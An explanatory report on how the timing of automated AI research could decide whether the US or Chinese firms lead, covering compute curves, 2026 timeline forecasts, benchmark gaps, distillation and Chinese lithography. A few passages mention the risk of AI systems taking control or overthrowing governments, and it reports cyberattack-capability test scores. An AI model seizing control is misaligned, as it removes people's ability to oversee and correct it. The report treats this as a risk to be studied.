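# How the arrival date of advanced AI changes which nations or firms lead

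## Why might the arrival date decide who leads?

A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some forecasters expect these systems to take over AI research within a year or two, and others expect that to take much longer. The date could affect who reaches that point first, because the country or company that leads today may not lead later. In early 2026, Dwarkesh Patel summed up the idea in the podcast episode *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* as "fast timelines, the US wins; long timelines, China wins", where "timelines" means forecasts of when some AI milestone will arrive.

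The guest, Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, agreed only in part. He thought China could catch up and eventually scale past the West if AI took longer to reach high capability than most of the podcast's guests believed. But he did not know what "fast" meant, and he thought the United States could pull away, perhaps through revenue and investment alone, without artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most of what human minds can do.

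By his estimate, nearly a trillion dollars was going into American data centres that year. OpenAI had ended 2025 with about two gigawatts of computing capacity, and he expected OpenAI and its rival Anthropic to have ten gigawatts each by the end of 2027, while Chinese laboratories were adding capacity far more slowly. If that spending earns high returns, they will fund further building, and the American economy will begin to grow faster. If the returns are middling, the United States will have paid for capacity that earns little, and China will have used the same years to bring its whole chip supply chain inside its borders.

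Dwarkesh Patel also pressed Dylan Patel to name the year when China would overtake the West and its partners in output of computing power, but he would not. SemiAnalysis bases its forecasts on land purchases, permits and turbine orders, which show what construction is coming in the next few years but very little about 2035.

### Two curves and a crossing year

The argument assumes that each side has a current position and a rate of growth, and that the leader is whichever side is ahead when advanced AI arrives. Moving the arrival date changes the leader only if one side overtakes the other between the old date and the new one. A side that starts ahead and also grows faster leads no matter when AI arrives.

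The *arrival date* is the year in which AI becomes able to fully automate AI research and development, the milestone that the research organisation Forethought uses in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). The height of the curves often stands for *compute*, the amount of AI computing power available, measured in chips, operations or gigawatts of data centre capacity. It can also stand for the quality of each side's models compared with the *frontier*, the most capable models at a given time. A *lead* is how far one country or company is ahead at the frontier, usually measured in months.

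Suppose, with invented numbers, that country A has 100 units of compute at the start of 2026 and adds 30% a year, while country B has 25 units and adds 50% a year.

| Start of year | Country A | Country B | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100 | 25 | A, by 4 to 1 |
| 2027 | 130 | 38 | A, by 3.5 to 1 |
| 2030 | 286 | 127 | A, by 2.3 to 1 |
| 2035 | 1,060 | 961 | A, by 1.1 to 1 |
| 2036 | 1,379 | 1,442 | B, narrowly |
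| 2045 | 14,619 | 55,421 | B, by 3.8 to 1 |

The curves cross after about 9.7 years, in September 2035. This time is the logarithm of the starting ratio divided by the logarithm of the ratio of the growth factors, or ln(4) ÷ ln(1.50 ÷ 1.30). A leads if AI arrives in either 2027 or 2030, so those three years make no difference to who is first. If AI arrives in 2045, B leads comfortably.

The crossing year is very sensitive to the growth rates. If B grows at 40% instead of 50%, the curves cross in 2044, nine years later, and if B grows at 30% they never cross. A's margin in units can also mislead. It widens from 75 at the start of 2026 to about 200 at the start of 2033, less than three years before B overtakes. An observer who looked only at that margin would think for most of the time before the crossing that A was pulling away.

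Real growth is less regular than this, and governments try to alter it. The United States, for example, uses *export controls* to limit sales of advanced chips, and the machines that make them, to China. In terms of the two curves, these controls are an attempt to lower a rival's growth rate.

In Dylan Patel's account, the arrival date and the growth rates both depend on how quickly AI improves and how well it pays, whereas the simple version of the picture treats them as separate facts. Fast progress brings the arrival date closer and also steepens the American curve, because the spending earns its returns. Slow progress delays arrival and flattens that curve. An arrival in 2045 would therefore probably mean that much of the current American investment had disappointed, so it isn't enough to extend today's trends by nineteen years.

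### Being first, staying first, and whether it matters

Who is ahead in the year advanced AI arrives could matter a great deal because there may be an *intelligence explosion*, which is rapid progress once AI improves AI. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) traces the concept to the mathematician I. J. Good's idea that the smarter AI gets, the faster it can make itself smarter. Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops that could drive such an explosion: better software, better chip designs and the production of more chips.

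If the process is quick enough, a modest early lead could grow into a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The holder might then cause *lock-in*, in which institutions or values become very hard to change for a very long time.

The phrase "the US wins" combines three separate questions: who gets there first, whether they stay ahead, and whether it matters which contender it is. The two curves help answer only the first question.

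Whether the advantage lasts depends on how fast the explosion is and how easily rivals can copy the result. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect automated AI research in 2027 if nobody slows down, but they also think China will probably be able to steal the recipe for training such a system, and perhaps the trained model itself. That would suggest that an American company will be first but that a rival will soon catch up. Forethought expects later arrivals to bring slower explosions, so a six-month lead in 2045 may be worth much less than one in 2027.

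Whether it matters who leads depends on what each contender would do with the power and whether it would keep it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano puts the chance of a disastrous outcome at 50% if developers move as fast as they can, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. If AI systems took control, the nationality of the company that built them would hardly matter. Smith has grown sceptical that the intelligence explosion is the right thing to debate.

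### Which dates are live in late 2026

Forecasts moved sharply in November 2026, prompted by a report from METR, an independent evaluation organisation that had spent three months inside Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, took this to mean that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, that outcome had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive version of the group's model. Lifland and colleagues therefore revised their forecast. They care most about the "superhuman AI researcher" milestone, which is close to full automation of AI research. It is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than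 on the world's best human researchers working without AI. All of them now think it will likely come in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028.

Their methods give different dates. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line puts the milestone at the end of 2027, while extending what staff report about their own productivity gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives a median of February 2027 when limited to runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up, and a later date when the runs must also show a slower pace in May 2026. The forecasts have also been unstable. In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for a lesser milestone, the automation of coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Kokotajlo,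 the group's most bullish member, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

Other forecasters moved in the same direction. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that some experts now say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Without any slowing, Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but he would be surprised if developers did nothing to slow down and still had nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

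Dwarkesh Patel also expects advanced AI sooner than he did earlier in 2026, when he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and to match or exceed the best experts in every field by 2030. By his own slogan, the United States wins in the kind of world he now expects.

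The dissenters object to different parts of the case. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides it into the claims that AI research will be automated within a few years, that superintelligence will follow soon afterwards, and that the world will be transformed soon after that. Karthik Tadepalli mainly disputes the step from automated research to superintelligence. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), Tadepalli points out that METR's evidence concerns only AI research. Progress in other fields might stall for lack of data from those fields, and METR's findings inside Anthropic don't rule that out. Even if this objection is correct, it doesn't change the arrival date, which refers only to the automation of AI research.

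Tadepalli also argues that Anthropic may have progressed faster partly because it gave its researchers more compute for experiments, in which case less of the faster progress was due to AI. The staff reports of productivity also look too high. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount to use frontier models instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli takes that to imply a speed-up of about 1.3 times. The two figures are not fully comparable, because OpenAI's question measures only the gain over GPT-5.2, which is itself useful. Still, the gap between 1.3 and 7 is wide, which is a reason to treat the 2027 forecasts as less settled than the AI Futures Project suggests.

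Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, grants that models will be superhuman at engineering large computing systems within a few years, but thinks this will make experiments much easier without making the models dramatically different in nature. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree more strongly with the forecasters. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) groups AI with electricity and the internet and rejects the view of it as a potentially superintelligent entity. If they are right, there may be no single year when it makes sense to compare the two curves.

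The AI researcher Ege Erdil gives the clearest later date, with a median of 2040 for full automation, according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Yet Erdil also sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance at more than 50%. Much of the disagreement is about how well success at clean, checkable tasks carries over to messy ones, such as managing staff and suppliers. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) treats the difference between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI.

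Recent progress has matched the forecasts of people who expect earlier dates more closely. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public had expected far too little. AI experts had also expected too little, while company leaders had expected slightly too much. But 18 months is too short to show whether a bottleneck will slow progress later. Arrival dates from 2027 to the early 2040s all remain plausible, though the early ones now seem much more likely than they did a year ago. The leader could change over that period. Forethought expects an American front-runner in 2027 and roughly even odds between the two countries by 2045.

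### Why a few years could matter for a very long time

Some of the interest in this question comes from longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future deserve great moral weight. The arrival date might seem to matter little to them. If civilisation lasts another million years, an eight-year delay is less than 0.001 per cent of that time, and any benefits from AI will come slightly later and last almost as long.

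An otherwise trivial delay affects all the years that follow if it changes who holds power while lasting institutions take shape. To assess this, Forethought multiplies the chance of avoiding an AI takeover by the value of the future if humanity avoids one, and the arrival date affects both terms. A longer wait gives researchers more time to learn how to control AI and institutions more time to prepare, but it also makes it more likely that authoritarian governments, above all China's, will have a large say in what happens next. A shorter wait raises the risk that a handful of people, quite possibly Americans, will control most of the world's resources.

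Forethought offers this argument as a rough research note. The argument depends on the moral and political judgement that authoritarian influence makes the future worse, and on the early advantage lasting. If rivals catch up within a year or two, or if later generations can undo what the first leader did, the arrival date's effect on who leads would again matter little for the far future.

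## Who leads now, and by how much?

The United States leads China by four to eight months on most measurements. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. In autumn 2026, the gap was the smallest on record in some reports and widening in others. The reports differ in what they test, which models they include, and whether they measure the gap in months or as a percentage.

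A few months is a substantial lead at the current pace. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) estimates that the length of software task AI can complete doubles about every four months. On that trend, a country four months behind has models that can complete tasks half as long as the leader's can, and a country eight months behind, a quarter as long.

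### The gap on a general index

Epoch's main measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks (tests) into one number. The method comes from school examinations. Epoch estimates how hard each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, then finds the ability score that best predicts all of a model's results. This allows two models to be placed on the same scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

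For each day in its data, Epoch takes the best Chinese model and finds the last date on which the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap is the time between the two dates. It averaged seven months between 2023 and December 2025 and never fell below four. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model overtook GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

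For 2026, Epoch AI compared closed models with *open-weight* ones, which anyone can download and run. This is a fair stand-in for the national gap, because the leading American models are closed and nearly all the leading Chinese ones are open. From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open models were four months behind on average, and 8 ECI points behind.

The 8-point gap suggests a lag longer than four months. Epoch AI calculated from scores collected on 1 September 2026 that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). At that pace, a gain of 8 points takes about seven months. The four-month figure is shorter because Epoch counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed model was better by a statistically significant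 margin, so the open model could score somewhat lower. When Epoch required the open model to score strictly higher, the gap grew to six months.

Moonshot, a Beijing company, released a stronger Chinese model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026. It scored 157.3 on the ECI, against 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the best American model at the time. The 5.2-point gap equals 4.4 months of progress at 14 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had passed Kimi K3's level on 5 March, which also puts the lag at 4.4 months.

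A gap measured by matching also grows every day until the next Chinese release. By 1 September it had reached almost six months, although neither country's best model had changed. Kimi K3's score is uncertain by about 2.5 points either way, which adds another two months of uncertainty to the gap.

### Hidden tests, public tests and votes

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a longer gap. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, on nine benchmarks in cyber security, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 appeared to match American models that were only two months old.

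CAISI's scoring also borrows from examinations. It assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), and it finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, giving each of the five fields equal weight. V4 came close to the best American model on well-known public benchmarks and fell far behind on the others:

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
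|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 99% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 81% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | CAISI's selection from a training site | 71% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Semi-private | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (software) | Private | 78% | 44% |

Developers can tune a model to tests they can see, even unintentionally. Epoch similarly says that its own four-month figure may be too low because open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks. The public mathematics tests also can't show much of a gap, because both models get nearly everything right.

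CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the contest, but it fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, and other evidence broadly supports its finding. DeepSeek acknowledges in its technical paper that it trails the frontier by three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Epoch's scores imply that V4 was six and a half months behind with the one-point tolerance and eight and a half without it. Some of the remaining difference comes from the choice of model. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4, scored almost two points higher on the ECI and was about five months behind.

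Preference votes give much smaller gaps. Stanford University's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7% in March 2026, on a leaderboard where people see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Top models score roughly 1,500 on such a leaderboard, so 2.7% is about 40 points, which means voters prefer the American answer about 56% of the time. Voters tend to ask everyday questions that several models answer well, so their votes are weak evidence of how models compare on the hardest work, which is what matters for automating AI research.

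### Coding, mathematics and hacking

A model can match the frontier in one kind of work and trail badly in another. In results Moonshot published on 35 benchmarks, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic tasks, and none tested cyber security or serious mathematics. In early results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

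China is closest in coding. According to scaling01, the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat every other model at building web pages and matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. Faster low-level code directly helps AI research because it lets a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips.

The top American models have a large lead over China's Kimi K3 in hacking. In July 2026 two government institutes, Britain's AISI and America's CAISI, tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws (UK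 AISI and CAISI, 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*). In a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5.

The large difference in scores need not mean a long delay. Earlier that month, Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that the best open models were four to seven months behind on hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Two American models had made unusually large jumps in April, so a follower only a few months behind could still score less than half as much.

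UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's next model, released in October, performed about as well on three new simulated networks as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 from June. That is a lag of about four months, and the institute concluded that the gap had broadly held. The result is more striking because Moonshot had deliberately reduced the model's hacking abilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

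### Why the autumn estimates disagree

Reports of a record-small gap mostly express it as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models trailed US models by 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and from 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%.

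A lead of several months can look small as a percentage. Kimi K3 scores 5.2 points below Claude Fable 5 on the ECI, a gap equal to 3.2% of Fable 5's score, or 4.4 months. Even a nine-month gap would be only about 6%. Percentages are a poor guide to the size of a lead because the zero point of such an index is arbitrary, though a series from a single index can still show whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

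By December the American lead seemed to be growing instead of shrinking. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, gave the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, a score of 47, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. American models took all of the top ten places. In January the gap had been 4 points, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. Part of the change comes from the index itself, which now gives 60% of its weight to unpublished questions and 55% to complex tasks that a model carries out as an agent, so the January and December figures are not strictly comparable. But new models also widened the gap, from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1.

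In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall behind by up to nine months, and linked the danger to export controls and a crackdown on copying. Summer estimates of the gap came just after a strong Chinese release, while year-end estimates came after several American ones. The American lead was probably longer in December than in July, but one round of releases is weak evidence of a trend.

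### Looking backward and looking forward

Nearly all of these estimates are backward-looking, meaning that they measure the age of the American model China has just matched. A forward-looking gap is the time until China matches today's best American model. If the two countries are D points apart, the backward-looking gap is D divided by the leader's rate of progress, and the forward-looking gap is D divided by the follower's. The two gaps are equal when both sides improve at the same steady rate. If the leader gains 14 points a year and the follower 10, an 8-point difference is a backward-looking gap of about 7 months and a forward-looking gap of almost 10.

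In July scaling01 estimated a backward-looking gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months for Kimi K3. For the forward-looking gap, scaling01 projected when Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched on 7 April with an estimated ECI score of 161. The trend for the best Chinese models reached that score in March 2027, eleven months after the launch. The separate trends for Moonshot and its rival Z.ai reached it in late December 2026, about 8.6 and 8.8 months after the launch.

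These forecasts now look somewhat too long. They used a preliminary score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, but Epoch's later figure is almost two points higher, a difference equal to about a month and a half of progress at the frontier. In hacking, Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched June's frontier by October, only six months after Mythos Preview appeared.

The real gap can differ from the gap between public releases because companies hold some models back. Anthropic's staff had access to a Mythos Preview model from 24 February, six weeks before the public launch. American companies also withhold models for commercial and safety reasons, and scaling01 suspects that their more thorough safety testing hides perhaps another month of their lead. Epoch gives withheld models as a second reason its four-month estimate may be too low.

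The forward-looking gap between internal models matters most for how the arrival date affects who leads. If an American company automates AI research in 2027, it will have the advantage to itself until a Chinese company does the same. No published benchmark measures that interval directly.

### What a compute advantage is worth in months

Forecasts for the 2030s depend heavily on compute, so it helps to convert a compute advantage into months of lead. The blogger Scott Alexander has suggested that ten times as much compute gives a lead of 12 to 24 months. If each further factor of ten adds the same amount, a side with R times its rival's compute leads by (12 to 24) × log₁₀(R) months.

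| Compute ratio | Lead in months |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 1 | 2–4 |
| 2 to 1 | 4–7 |
| 4 to 1 | 7–14 |
| 10 to 1 | 12–24 |
| 36 to 1 | 19–37 |

Each doubling of the compute ratio adds 4 to 7 months to the lead, however large the ratio already is, so a rival can remove most of a large compute disadvantage and still gain only a year or two.

The range may reflect different assumptions about growth in effective compute (chips multiplied by software efficiency). Suppose the leader has ten times as much effective compute as a follower, and the follower repeats the leader's path. The follower will reach the leader's present level in 12 months if its effective compute grows tenfold a year, and in 24 months if it grows about 3.2-fold. Faster growth shortens the wait for a given ratio, although more progress happens in each month.

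The conversion is very rough. Huxiu cites an estimate that gives a leading American laboratory compute equal to 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, at least 36 times as much as DeepSeek has. The formula would put DeepSeek 19 to 37 months behind, but the measurements of V4 Pro put it 6.5 to 8.5 months behind. The compute estimate is from December and V4 came out in April, but even allowing for that gap, the formula seems to overstate the current lead by a factor of two or more. It assumes that the follower works alone, which isn't true of Chinese laboratories.

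### How followers stay close on little compute

The final training run for a model needs much less compute than a laboratory owns. Most of the rest goes on experiments, discarded attempts and serving customers. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025. An Nvidia H100-class chip running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so roughly 4,000 such chips could complete the run in a month. A more speculative estimate is that OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 16 times as many operations. More training compute does not always produce a much better model. xAI's Grok 4 used perhaps 120 times as much as Kimi K2 Thinking and scored less than one ECI point higher.

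Followers also need fewer experiments. A laboratory at the frontier has to try many ideas that fail, while its rivals can read the published methods, study the open models and see from each new release what is possible. They need skilled researchers to make use of this, and China has such researchers. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese laboratories and wants tighter export controls, describes their talent as world-class and says that a shortage of compute holds them back.

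Another method is *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities. The developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. It can also use the stronger model to grade the weaker one's attempts. Either way, the developer gets some of the benefit of the leader's research without repeating it.

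Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of large-scale distillation of American models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the American security think tank CNAS, describes distillation, smuggled chips and rented foreign hardware as parts of a wider effort to offset a growing shortage of compute. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) argues that distillation is a widely accepted industry technique that American companies have recast as theft and a national security threat.

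Nobody has measured how many months distillation is worth. By scaling01's calculation, the leading Chinese laboratories have improved faster than the American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, starting between August and October 2025, despite having less compute. Distillation could explain this, but so could the general ease of catching up, heavy training on the skills that the index tests, or the choice to look only at the two fastest-improving Chinese companies. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3's weakness at hacking may be another sign of distillation. The public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with attacks, so they would give a copier fewer good examples to learn from.

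A country that copies a model's abilities still needs chips to run it. A country with more and better chips can run more copies of an equally good model, and run them faster, which would matter a great deal if those copies were doing AI research. The low cost of Chinese models used to compensate for China's disadvantage in chips. In the British tests published in July, a long hacking run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. By December, according to Huxiu, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, while Z.ai's newer GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 and scored 15 points lower.

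Distillation also depends on access to the leading models. The White House has issued a memorandum against distillation, both houses of Congress are considering bills, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to coordinate their defences. If these measures work, the gap should widen. A company that automated its own research could go further by keeping its best models in-house, where rivals couldn't query them. Its lead after the arrival date might then grow well beyond the four to eight months that outsiders measure today, unless rivals stole the model itself, as the AI Futures Project expects China could.

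## How does the supply of AI chips shift over time?

Chinese laboratories can copy methods and imitate models much more easily than they can copy chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power in 2026 as the American company Nvidia. Whether China could overtake the United States in the 2030s depends mainly on its *domestic chip supply*, meaning the chips it can make without foreign machines, memory or factories.

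Making an AI chip takes four main steps. Lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon wafers, a factory turns the wafers into processors, a memory maker supplies stacks of fast memory, and a packaging plant joins processors and memory into a finished chip. China can do all four to some extent, but the weakest step limits how many chips it can make.

### Lithography

China is furthest behind in lithography, which uses light to transfer a pattern from a mask (a kind of stencil) onto a wafer. Manufacturing generations have labels such as "28 nanometre (nm)" and "7 nm", and a smaller number means more transistors in the same area. Immersion *deep ultraviolet (DUV)* machines, the older type, pass the light through a layer of very pure water to sharpen the image. They can print features of the 28 nm class in one exposure. Chipmakers can reach the 7 nm class with them by exposing a layer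 several times, but this takes longer and causes more defects. *Extreme ultraviolet (EUV)* machines use light of a much shorter wavelength and can make more advanced chips efficiently.

The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of EUV machines, and export controls have kept all of them out of China. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes its 7 nm chips with ASML's DUV machines. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

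The state-owned Chinese company Shanghai Aishengna has delivered its first five immersion lithography machines, and factories are testing them at 28 nm, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that China plans to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts ASML's output at 130 a year. China's flagship machine is not fully domestic, because it contains lenses that the German company Zeiss sells only to ASML, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*.

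Forecasts of when China will make DUV machines in volume differ by several years. TrendForce reports that UBS analysts expect it in two to five years, or between 2028 and 2031. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told Dwarkesh Patel that China would certainly have fully domestic DUV machines by 2030, and guessed that it might be building about 100 a year by then. The AI Futures Project expects machines good enough for 7 nm chips to reach large-scale commercial use only in the mid-2030s, and EUV machines in the late 2030s.

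The AI Futures Project bases its dates on ASML's history. One method starts from the year China's effort began and adds the time the global industry needed to go from early development to commercial production. The other matches China's best current machine to an old ASML machine and adds the time ASML needed from there.

| Machine | Method | Starting year | Years added | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
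| DUV for 7 nm chips | Industry history | 2002 or 2011 | 30 or 27 | 2032–2038 |
| DUV for 7 nm chips | Matching machine | 2025 | 8 or 11 | 2033–2036 |
| EUV for 5 nm chips | Industry history | 2015 or 2021 | 23 | 2038–2044 |
| EUV for 5 nm chips | Matching machine | 2025 | 12 or 14 | 2037–2039 |

This forecast concerns mass production at 7 nm. The Aishengna deliveries a month later were of five machines, in tests at 28 nm, which is far from that, though *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, presents them as discrediting the forecast. The AI Futures Project matched China's 2025 prototype to ASML's position in 2007, two years before ASML shipped the first of its main line of immersion machines. On that schedule, China would ship its equivalent in 2027. If the machines are comparable, China is about a year ahead of that schedule.

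### From a working machine to mass production

ASML had EUV machines working in some form in the early 2010s, but they weren't accurate or reliable enough for factory use. Dylan Patel says mass production took another five to seven years. The AI Futures Project counts 13 years from ASML's first demonstration machines in 2006 to commercial production in 2019.

A chipmaker needs a lithography machine that can print wafers quickly, day after day, with very few errors. Engineers find most of the faults by running real wafers, so the toolmaker and the chipmaker must work together for years. When a chip fails, they have to work out whether the lithography machine or some other step caused the fault. Chinese chipmakers have been reluctant to do this work with domestic machines because an ASML machine produces more good chips per day. Export controls on ASML's machines give them a stronger reason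 to do it.

China finished an EUV prototype in early 2025. It generates EUV light but had not made a working chip when Reuters reported on it late that year. Its builders used parts from older ASML machines and relied heavily on former ASML employees. A Shanghai start-up has also shown a 15-watt EUV light source and says that 90% of it is domestic. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts the light source three to five years from mass production. ASML needed about 250 watts before chipmakers could use EUV in volume, and at 15 watts each exposure would take roughly 17 times as long.

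If mass production follows China's 2025 EUV prototype by five to seven years, it would begin in 2030–2032. That is probably too early, because the prototype hasn't made a chip, so it is closer to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 than to its machines of the early 2010s. UBS also thinks a Chinese EUV machine is unlikely within a decade.

China has advantages that ASML lacked. It knows what worked, so it can skip failed approaches such as ASML's early attempt to make EUV light from xenon. It can hire ASML's engineers and steal its designs, and a state fund with $48 billion to invest has named lithography as a target. But ASML could rely on suppliers that already led the world in lenses and lasers, while Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the light-sensitive chemicals that China's DUV machines need.

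AI could also speed up chipmaking research by writing control software, improving simulations and getting more from each experiment. The AI Futures Project considers this a large source of uncertainty. Forecasts of China's chip supply therefore depend partly on when advanced AI arrives. If AI can automate research in 2027, a forecast based on how quickly human engineers worked in the 2010s may underestimate China's progress in the 2030s.

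### Making the processors

SMIC is the only Chinese company that makes 7 nm-class processors for other firms. Fifteen chip companies are competing for its 7 nm capacity (Liang and Li, 2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*). Its factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*), and its revenue rose again to a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*). SMIC clearly has enough customers but struggles to make enough advanced chips for them.

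SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The process that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to improve density by only 20% and TSMC to keep its twofold advantage through 2030.

Large chips are especially hard for SMIC to make. Defects land roughly at random on a wafer, so the share of dies (single pieces of silicon) that work is about e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the die's area. Epoch assumes a 70% success rate for a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work. The formula gives 18% for the 665 mm² dies in Huawei's 2025 AI chip and 35% for the 400 mm² dies in its 2026 chip, which is probably why Huawei made the newer dies smaller.

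In *Can China even build data center AI chips?*, TechInsights doubts that N+3 will be commercially viable for data-centre chips, because too few of the large dies will work. Epoch expects Huawei to use N+3 for its AI chips in 2026 and 2027, so its forecasts for Huawei are too high if TechInsights is right.

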